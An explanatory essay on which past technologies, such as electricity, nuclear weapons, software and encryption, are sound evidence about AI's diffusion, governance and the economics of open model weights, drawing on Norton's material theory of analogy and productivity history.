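# What past technologies can tell us about advanced AI

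## When a past technology is evidence about AI

People often try to predict the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) from the history of an older technology, usually electricity, the internet, nuclear technology or biotechnology. Philosophers call this reasoning by analogy. The reasoner takes a conclusion about a familiar case, the source, and applies it to a less familiar case, the target. Here the source is the past technology and the target is AI.

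Writers who compare AI to different technologies reach very different conclusions. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor liken AI to electricity. Because factories took decades to gain much from electric power, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, and they see no need for drastic policy. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) compares AI to nuclear weapons. He writes that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated an arms agreement in the 1980s and that Trump and Xi must now do the same for AI, with a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) also take nuclear weapons as a precedent in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*.

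Both sides could be right, since a technology that spreads slowly might still need a treaty, but in practice the two comparisons support different policies. If AI takes decades to change much, governments can adapt through ordinary lawmaking, and a pause would mostly deprive them of the benefits. Ordinary lawmaking may come too late, though, if AI is like the bomb. Someone who finds both comparisons natural needs a way to tell which, if either, is evidence about AI.

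### Models, weights and agents

Whether a past technology is evidence about AI depends on what AI systems are. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The weights make up a file, and anyone who has it can copy it like any other file.

Training sets a model's weights. A computer runs the model on an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and measures how far off the prediction was. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training often reward whole answers or actions that people or automatic checks rate highly. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Running a model is a separate step that takes much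 less computation. A user supplies an input, and a computer works out the output using the weights set in training.

A model alone produces an output and stops. An AI agent is a model inside a scaffold, a layer of ordinary software that lets it continue. The scaffold passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back in as new input, and keeps a memory of what has happened, so the model can choose its next step based on the last one. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of Claude Code, the scaffold that turns Anthropic's Claude models into coding agents. Unlike dynamos and warheads, an AI system can have autonomy, the capacity to pursue a goal through many steps without a person choosing each one.

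### Why counting resemblances does not help

AI resembles both electricity and the nuclear bomb, which makes it hard to choose between them by resemblance alone. Like electricity, AI looks like a general-purpose technology, because firms across most of the economy can use it, it improves over time, and it prompts further inventions. But according to a 2024 piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, advanced AI models also resemble nuclear explosives in that they depend on finite physical inputs, advanced chips in one case and enriched uranium or plutonium in the other. Few actors hold those inputs. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. The same piece says the resemblance is limited, because nuclear programmes divide sharply into civil and military ones and AI does not.

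It would be easy to add a dozen entries to either list, and the lists give no way to decide whether the missing line between civil and military uses should count against the shared need for scarce inputs, or how heavily.

This problem affects any analogy scored by counting likenesses and differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) states the rule such scoring would need, which is that support for the conclusion rises with the number of known likenesses and falls with the number of known differences. This rule counts irrelevant likenesses as evidence. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is congruent with" among line segments. In both cases, for instance, if one thing matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, so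 the rule would treat this as at least slight evidence that congruent line segments gather in groups, when it is no evidence at all.

Two cases from real science are better matched. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He inferred that lightning would also share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal, and he was right. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they might have inhabitants, but nobody has found any. Franklin's list was longer, but he ended it with "Let the experiment be made" rather than rest his case on its length.

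Greater similarity between two cases can even weaken an argument from one to the other. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes give some reason to think that simple life could exist, or could once have existed, on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life less likely, so this added similarity counts against finding life there now.

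### Norton's answer

The philosopher of science John Norton concludes from failures like these, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), that no general principle entitles anyone to infer that things alike in some ways are alike in others. In his view, an inference by analogy is exactly as good as the particular fact, true of both source and target, that connects what the reasoner already knows to the conclusion. Norton calls this the "fact of analogy"; a plainer name is the warranting fact. People find out whether it is true by investigating it.

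Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo watched the boundary between light and dark move across the lunar surface. Bright points appeared in the dark part ahead of the boundary, grew, and merged with it, much as sunrise on earth lights mountain peaks before the plains. Norton reconstructs this as an argument from one fact about both bodies, that straight rays of sunlight cast their shadows, although it looks like an argument from resemblance. Given that fact, geometry shows that a point that lights up early must stand high above the surface. Its distance from the boundary gives its height, which Galileo estimated at four miles for the tallest. The earth is only a convenient example. A head turning in a lantern-lit room would have worked as well, since the tip of the nose lights up first.

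The moon also has dark depressions that look like seas and are still called seas, though they hold no water. This visual resemblance was also a reasonable one, but no underlying fact supported it.

Galileo took a risk in accepting the fact he relied on. He himself speculated that a dense substance covers the moon and affects the light passing through it. If that effect were strong enough, it could have produced the bright points without any mountains. He could have removed this doubt by learning more about the moon, but not by listing more ways in which it is like the earth.

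Even a strong analogy can fail, so it is not enough to warn people against weak ones, as logic textbooks do. Early nineteenth-century physicists knew that heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid flows, and inferred that heat is conserved, as a fluid is. The analogy was strong given what they knew, but James Joule and others showed that heat is not conserved, because heat and work convert into each other. Norton therefore treats similarities as mostly a convenient way of talking, which suggests that a comparison may add nothing once someone has stated the fact behind it.

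### The Reynolds analogy

A warranting fact can also be true only in some conditions. Norton's best illustration is an engineering example named after Osborne Reynolds, who studied heat in steam boilers in the 1870s.

When hot gas flows through a tube with a cooler wall, it loses heat to the wall. It also loses momentum to friction at the wall, which causes the pressure to drop along the tube. In turbulent flow, eddies keep carrying gas between the middle of the tube and the wall, and the gas carries both its momentum and its heat with it. So a single process plausibly sets the rate of both losses.

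A short calculation turns this idea into an equation. Suppose that heat and momentum both obey

loss per second per unit of wall area = K × (average concentration in the gas − concentration at the wall),

where K measures how quickly the flow carries the quantity to the wall. Let the gas have density ρ, heat capacity c and average speed v, and let the tube have diameter D and length L.

For heat, the difference in concentration is ρcΔT, where ΔT is the temperature difference between gas and wall. Engineers write the heat loss as hΔT, with h as the heat transfer coefficient, so K for heat is h/(ρc).

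For momentum, the concentration is ρv in the gas and zero at the wall, where friction brings the gas to rest. The pressure drop ΔP acts on a cross-section of πD²/4, and friction over a wall area of πDL balances the resulting force. The momentum loss per unit of wall area is therefore ΔP·D/(4L), and dividing by ρv gives K = ΔP·D/(4Lρv).

Engineers sum up friction and heat transfer in two pure numbers, the friction factor f and the Stanton number St:

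f = (D/L) · ΔP / (ρv²/2)

St = h / (ρcv)

Rewritten with these, K comes to v·f/8 for momentum and v·St for heat. If one process carries both, the two values of K are equal, and

f/8 = St.

The equation is useful because pressure is much easier to measure than heat flow. An engineer who finds a friction factor of 0.02 can infer a Stanton number of 0.0025, and from that the rate of heating.

Measurements can also refute the equation, and for many flows they have. It holds for gases in turbulent flow, though only as a fairly poor approximation. It fails for liquids, even turbulent ones, and in laminar flow, where the fluid moves in smooth lines and no eddies mix it. Engineers found these limits by measuring f and St in one flow after another and comparing them, not by weighing the ways in which friction is and is not like heat transfer.

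So the Reynolds analogy supports an inference only under the conditions where its warranting fact holds. Appearances are a poor guide to where those conditions end, since water surging through a pipe looks much like gas surging through one. A comparison between AI and an older technology could have similar limits. It might hold for a model that only answers questions and fail for an agent that works unattended for a week, even if both use the same weights.

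### Four questions

Norton's account comes down to four questions that anyone can put to a comparison between AI and a past technology:

1. What exactly is the fact that covers both cases?
2. Was it true of the past technology?
3. Is it true of AI?
4. Does it support this particular conclusion?

It is often most useful to ask which fact a comparison depends on, because people who offer comparisons seldom say. Sanders, for instance, does not state what made the arms agreement of the 1980s possible. Rival powers may bind themselves whenever both fear the same catastrophe, or only when each can also count the other's weapons. Rivals developing AI might share such a fear but be unable to count each other's systems, in which case the precedent would be much weaker than it sounds.

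The electricity comparison holds up better against the four questions, though only for some conclusions. It rests roughly on the fact that an organisation gains little from a general-purpose technology until it has rearranged its work around it. According to the history that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay relies on, factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their plants around production lines. The same is plausibly true of a firm that adopts AI, which has to change its habits and workflows and learn where the system goes wrong. It would become less true if AI agents could do most of the rearranging themselves.

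Where the fact does hold, it supports the conclusion that economic effects will come slowly, but not that misuse will. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point about their own argument in May 2026, noting that an attacker can do harm without first going through the slow process of getting an organisation to adopt the technology. Their optimism about misuse has to rest instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more and whether society builds up its defences.

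The questions also show where people disagree. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the nuclear comparison, arguing that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists piece treats advanced chips as such a bottleneck. This is a factual dispute about AI, to be judged on evidence about chips rather than on the number of similarities between AI and nuclear technology.

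Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, raises a serious objection to Norton's account that matters for a subject as young as AI. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal rule separates good analogies from bad and that successful ones nearly always turn out to have a fact behind them. But he thinks that facts alone give too little guidance early in an inquiry, when the common fact is often what the researcher hopes to find. For example, some nineteenth-century physicists guessed that the sharp lines in the light from hydrogen arise as the notes of a tuning fork do, and they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence for the guess, but Bartha considers it a sensible one to test. His standard for such cases is that the target must share at least one of the features that matter in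 the source and must not be known to lack any of them. Meeting this standard shows only that the analogy's conclusion deserves investigation. In *Author's responses*, Norton (2021) replies that he is asking what makes an inference good, not how scientists come upon good analogies. He maintains that the hydrogen inference was a fallacy, however reasonable it looked, because the lines have a quantum-mechanical origin and the supposed common fact was false. The two positions can be combined. An unchecked comparison between AI and the bomb, or AI and the dynamo, can justify a research project by Bartha's standard, but believing the resulting forecast requires what Norton asks for, a common fact that has been checked and found true.

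## The case from electricity for slow diffusion

American factories first drove machinery with electric motors in about 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Their productivity did not start to rise quickly until after 1919. The strongest case that AI will take decades to change the economy rests on that delay of about thirty-five years, and on the argument that the quality of the motors had little to do with it.

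### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, pieced the history together from what engineers and factory managers wrote at the time. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. If a main shaft broke, work stopped in the entire room and sometimes the entire factory.

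At first, electricity changed almost none of this. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor that turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This was sensible because the shafts were already in place and only the power source had to change. Many large plants had no reason to switch at all, because a big steam engine was still cheaper to run.

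During the 1890s some manufacturers cut the shafting into short lengths and gave each length its own motor and its own group of machines. General Electric ran 43 motors this way at its works in Schenectady, New York. An owner could now shut down one department while the others kept working, or put a workshop in a wing that no shaft from the main building could easily reach. Most engineers still advised, with good reason, against giving every machine its own motor. Machines in a group seldom all needed full power at once, so separate motors often required five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor.

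Factories came to favor separate motors anyway, because they got rid of the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and the rooms became brighter and much cleaner. At a technical meeting in 1901, an engineering professor reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. That figure came from manufacturers who had already chosen electricity, so it may be too high.

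Even a much smaller gain would have outweighed the savings on energy. Driving machines in groups typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so this lowered total cost by 0.75 percent at most. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

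The national figures that Devine collected show how far the gains trailed behind the motors.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share of factory drive power doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 percent. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David made this delay famous by comparing it to the slow productivity gains from computers. He dated electricity's effect on manufacturing productivity to the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. By then, slightly more than half of factory drive power was electric.

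Owners' slowness to rethink their factories only partly explains the delay. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines that could take a motor directly, and they were still working on the redesign in the late 1920s. Cheap power from utilities also came late. In 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Few owners would scrap equipment that worked, so the new layouts came mostly with new buildings. Electricity was also not the only cause of the productivity gains of the 1920s, when American labour markets and management methods were changing too.

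### The economics of a delayed payoff

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, give a general explanation for such delays. When a general-purpose technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. They call this "innovational complementarities", and it causes the delay. Cheap motors made it worth designing a new kind of lathe, and the new lathes made motors more useful. But if toolmakers and motor makers cannot foresee each other's next products, both may invest too little and too late.

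The lathe is a complement, something else that must change before the technology yields its benefits. Complements take time and money to build, and the effort may bring little benefit in the meantime. In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994), output and productivity at first grow slowly or even fall with each new general-purpose technology, and growth picks up only once enough complements exist.

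*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) adds that official statistics exaggerate the swing. Many complements are intangible, such as a new way of organising work or the skills of retrained staff. Firms spend resources on them, but national accounts mostly do not count the result as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $10 million in all. It buys an AI system, and ten of the workers spend the next year redesigning procedures and training their colleagues instead of producing goods. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, even though the ten workers have built an asset that cost $1 million. The following year they return to their old jobs, and the better procedures add $300,000 to the original $10 million of sales. Measured output per worker rises from $90,000 to $103,000, or 14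 percent. This overstates how much more productive the workers became that year, because the statistics excluded the asset when the firm built it but include the sales it generates. A graph of measured productivity over time therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

For the whole economy, with a single type of capital, the error in measured productivity growth is

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (i − k).

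Here m is the total value, visible and hidden, of what a firm builds per dollar of visible investment, s is visible investment's share of output, and i and k are the growth rates of investment and of the installed capital stock. Suppose each dollar of visible investment comes with two dollars of hidden investment, so m = 3, and visible investment is 2 percent of output. Early on, investment might grow by 30 percent a year and the capital stock by 10 percent. The statistics would then understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points. Later, with investment growing by 5 percent and the stock by 15 percent, they would overstate it by 0.4 points. If true productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year throughout, measured growth would be 0.7 percent early on and 1.9 percent later. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate.

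The intangible assets missing from the accounts can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting those tied to computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure for the end of 2017. They infer the size of these assets from the stock market, reasoning that a firm worth much more than its visible property must own something the accounts leave out. If investors overvalue technology firms, the estimate is too high.

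The J-curve also makes the slow-diffusion view harder to refute. Productivity figures would be weak in a technology's early years if firms were busy building complements, but also if the technology were a disappointment. Early statistics are therefore of little use to a forecaster, whether they are strong or weak.

### Speed limits from the laboratory to the workplace

In their April 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan apply this way of thinking to AI by distinguishing four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and organisations adjust. They argue that each has its own speed limit, so rapid invention need not bring rapid economic change.

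Invention slows down when researchers crowd into the same few ideas. Innovation takes time because developers have to turn a model that can do a task into a product that does it dependably. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Users then have to learn what a product is good for, which they do at human speed. After that, organisations have to change, as factories did when they electrified, and so do laws and norms.

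They also argue that slow adoption holds back innovation, because models have already learned most of what internet text can teach them and further progress has to come from experience in use. This argument is most convincing where answers can be tested only in the real world. It is less convincing in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answer and a developer can generate as much practice for its models as it can pay for.

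The case for long delays is strongest in safety-critical uses. According to Prospect's summary of the argument, hospitals have tried AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the systems have often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. A company that sells a writing assistant can release it and fix problems as they appear. A hospital that worked this way would be experimenting on its patients, so it has to collect its evidence first, including evidence about rare events.

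Radiology is good evidence that AI's capability alone does not replace a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan notes that forecasters instead expect the profession to grow for decades, and that nobody seems to have identified a particular ability that explains this. He suggests that a job may be more than the tasks it contains. The example cannot show how long other professions will last.

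In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later reduced their thesis to the causal claim that many steps lie between a more capable model and an effect on society, and that many of the limits along the way are external to AI systems. They therefore intend the thesis to hold even if AI begins to improve itself. A system that improved its own design would not thereby change a hospital's rules for approving equipment, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the thesis as the median outcome rather than a certainty, and they decline to predict what would follow once AI is far more advanced than today.

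### Fires, insurers and wiring codes

Some of the complements electricity needed, such as safety rules and equipment testing, came from outside the factory. Bad wiring started fires, and in the United States the insurers who paid for the damage wrote many of the first rules. In 1894 William Merrill set up a laboratory in Chicago, later called Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical equipment for insurers. Several rival wiring codes were in use by then. Insurers, engineers and other trades agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, fifteen years after Edison's first power stations opened.

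Fifteen years was a long wait for common rules, but many of those rules came from seeing how installations failed. They could also help electricity spread by giving owners and insurers a way to tell safe wiring from dangerous wiring. Once the wiring was sound, insurers had reason to welcome electric drive, because the old belts had passed between floors through holes that let fire spread. Devine found that many manufacturers paid lower fire premiums after installing motors for separate groups of machines.

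AI raises similar needs. Before a firm lets an agent handle its accounts or customers, the firm and its insurer will want to know who pays for the agent's mistakes. Courts, legislatures and insurers have to settle that question, however good the models become.

### The fact behind the comparison

Electricity supports the case for slow diffusion because the gains from a general-purpose technology depend on complements, which people and organisations make at their own pace.

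The evidence on electricity is good, partly because we can compare it with the earlier switch from water power to steam. When American factories made that switch earlier in the nineteenth century, they kept the same shafts and belts. Owners chose steam for its direct cost and because it worked in any place and season. Steam didn't require a new kind of factory, and it led to nothing like the reorganisation that later came with electricity. The large gains came only after electricity had made a new factory layout possible and owners had built it.

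It is harder to estimate a number of years from this fact. Part of electricity's long delay came from building power stations and redesigning machine tools, whereas an AI product reaches most offices through computers and internet connections they already have. A forecaster who applies the dynamo's forty years to AI is assuming that AI's complements take as long to build, which this fact does not show.

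The case from electricity also weakens as AI agents do more of the rearranging themselves. An agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, or draft the new procedures and training material. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts far faster change, disputes that human pace will keep setting the limit. But adoption can also require someone to give permission or accept liability, and an agent cannot simply produce either. The forecast depends less on the history of dynamos than on how much of the delay comes from work that agents can do and how much from decisions that people keep for themselves.

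### Newer technologies arrive sooner

The pace of adoption differs from one technology to the next, which suggests that it is not a fixed fact about people. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated each country's adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival there. Because records of first use are patchy, they inferred the arrival date from how use grew afterward, since growth tends to be fastest soon after a technology arrives and then level off. They set aside about a third of their estimates as implausible, mostly where the data were poor.

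The average adoption lag was 47 years, but it had been shrinking for two centuries. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it did not start with computers. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that it cannot continue indefinitely. At that rate, the lag would have shortened by 60 years in the 140 years between the opening of Edison's first stations in 1882 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which is more than the 47-year average.

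More recent data show that lags have shortened, though not for every technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimates an average lag of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. By its count, solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, although it dates the electric car from a 1973 prototype, and a different starting point would change the figure. Equipment that needs new infrastructure or stays expensive can still take decades to spread.

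These results are evidence against the view that AI will take decades just to reach its users. They are weaker evidence against the view that its economic gains will take decades, because a technology can arrive in a country without changing how firms there work. For 4G, Fink and colleagues measure how many people live within range of a network, whether or not anyone uses it productively. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how widely they eventually use them.

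The history of computers suggests that the slower process, reorganising firms around a new technology, has sped up less, if at all. In 1987, about two decades into the era of information technology, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Thirty years later, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the hidden investments firms make alongside software were still substantially affecting measured productivity. Firms were still paying to reorganise around software a generation after personal computers arrived in offices.

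## The case from software and the internet for fast copying

Software spreads faster than firms reorganise around it. Once a company has written a program, it can make a second copy in minutes for almost nothing and send it to another continent over the internet. A trained AI model is also a file, and can be copied in the same way. People who start from this fact expect AI to spread about as fast as people can download it, and they doubt that anyone could take it back afterwards. The history of electricity supports a very different forecast.

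### Why the second copy is nearly free

Economists understood this kind of good before there was much of a software industry. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that information costs a lot to produce and very little to pass on. Society gains most if everyone who can use it gets it for the cost of sending it, but at that price nobody earns back the cost of producing it. Charging more is hard because a single buyer can copy it and start selling it too.

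Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), built a theory of growth on the fact that designs are non-rival: one party can use a design without leaving less of it for others. A lathe serves one workshop at a time, but the drawing of the lathe can serve every workshop at once. Let A stand for a firm's designs, X for its rival inputs, such as machines and labour, and F(A, X) for its output. If the firm builds an identical second factory from the same designs, output doubles:

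F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

Doubling the machines and workers doubles output because the same designs can be reused. If the designs improve as well, output more than doubles. The equation also explains Arrow's difficulty. In a perfectly competitive market, machines and workers earn what they add to output. Because doubling them alone doubles output, their pay uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for the designer. Whoever pays for a design therefore has to charge more than the cost of copying it, with the help of secrecy, a patent or a licence.

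Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian turned this into business advice in *Information Rules* (1998). Suppose a program costs $50 million to write and 10 cents to deliver. The average cost is $50.10 with a million customers and 60 cents with 100 million, so the largest seller has a great advantage. Two sellers with the same product can drive the price down towards 10 cents, and then neither recovers the cost of writing it. In one of their examples, the phone company Nynex charged $10,000 in 1986 for a CD of New York telephone listings. A competitor that could not get phone companies' databases on reasonable terms hired workers in China to type in the printed phone books. More sellers followed, and the price fell below $20.

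### The encryption controls

The best historical test of whether a government can contain software is the American attempt to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government used it. Then academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Businesses also began to want encryption for their computer networks.

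The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to slow the spread of cryptography. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' institute that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. For about two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions, and American companies generally could not sell strong ones abroad unless a spare key was kept for authorised requests.

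In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program that brought strong encryption to ordinary personal computers, and copies soon turned up abroad. The US government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a printed book, which a reader overseas could scan back into a computer. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules on exporting encryption. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the industry regarded the change as a victory.

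Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users got it anyway. Those were probably the users who worried the security agencies most. There is also some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. The weakened "export-grade" encryption that the rules encouraged stayed in technical standards for years, and in 2023 researchers found related vulnerabilities in a radio standard that public safety organisations use. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any AI plan that depends heavily on controlling who gets software or model weights.

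The history of encryption is strong evidence that nobody can recall an AI model's weights once they are published, but weaker evidence that a company cannot guard weights it has kept private. An encryption method is a fairly short idea, and a good programmer anywhere could write a working version from a published paper, which is why foreign firms could supply what American firms could not. A paper describing an AI model does not contain its weights, so a reader who wants an equivalent model has to pay to train one.

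### Training, copying and running

Ordinary software is expensive to write but cheap to copy and run. AI is also expensive to develop and cheap to copy, but large models are expensive to run.

Training is the first-copy cost. As a rule of thumb, it takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, where a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights and a token is a word or piece of a word. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training then takes

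6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 12.5 million hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $25 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments and later rounds of training. Actual figures are hard to find. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but it has not disclosed how many chips or tokens it used in the main training run, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技.

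Copying is trivial by comparison. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which a link carrying 10 gigabits per second can move in a little over 13 minutes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot stores most of them in about half a byte each. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the total as about 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes on the same link.

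Anyone who downloads the file still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts, but it uses only 16 of them for any one token, plus some shared parts. Each step therefore uses about 104 billion parameters, which saves a lot of arithmetic. It doesn't save memory in the same way, because all the experts have to be ready in case the next token needs them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimates that the hardware would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. 爱范儿 calculates that someone using Mac minis would need about 25 of them just to hold the weights, and the result might still be too slow to use.

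One installation of a model can serve many people at once, but only up to its capacity, so a company running it has to add chips as use grows. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

Software spread quickly in the 1990s partly because people already owned computers that could run it. Anyone who received a copy of the encryption program PGP could use it that evening. The largest AI models are just as easy to copy, but most people don't own computers that can run them.

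### What cheap copying does and does not imply

Theft becomes more attractive when a thief can copy a $25 million asset in 13 minutes, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. A company can make this harder by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to transfer, which gives security staff time to spot the theft. The limit interferes little with normal use, since the answers a model sends to its users are tiny compared with the model.

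Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, for the same reason. A company that runs a model on its own machines can correct a fault, add a safeguard or switch the model off for everyone. Once other people have the weights, the company can make these changes only for its own customers.

Cheap copying also goes together with concentrated production. Few organisations can pay to produce the first copy of a frontier system, and those that do gain from spreading the cost over as many customers as possible. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees the same pattern in personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, where use spread widely while production stayed with a few firms.

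Open weights do not make AI free for everyone, because users still pay whoever supplies the chips. When Moonshot launched K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, it charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But open weights let other companies compete to supply the service. Six overseas platforms for running models supported K3 on the day its weights came out, according to 张 (2026) in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*.

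### Open weights in 2026

Much of the technology industry has taken the same side in the dispute over open weights as it took in the 1990s. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict downloadable models prematurely. 张 counted 133 signatories within days and named Anthropic as the notable absence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

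A developer can't recall a model after release, so it has to take precautions beforehand. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November. Its tests had shown the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

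Moonshot then compared models trained with and without the cuts. In the test, an agent received a program's source code and a hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The model trained on everything succeeded on 90.5 percent of tasks, and the released model, trained with the cuts, succeeded on 81 percent. The cuts doubled the failure rate but left most of the ability intact. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier K3 had succeeded on only 33.3 percent. Skill at finding and exploiting flaws evidently comes in large part from skill at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough chips could also try to train the missing ability back in.

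Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it does not extend what the best available AI can do in an attack. Moonshot also argues that the release helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This argument is reasonable as long as the closed models really are ahead and defenders use the time between those models' release and K3.1 Pro's.

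Several groups have measured that interval. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
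| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

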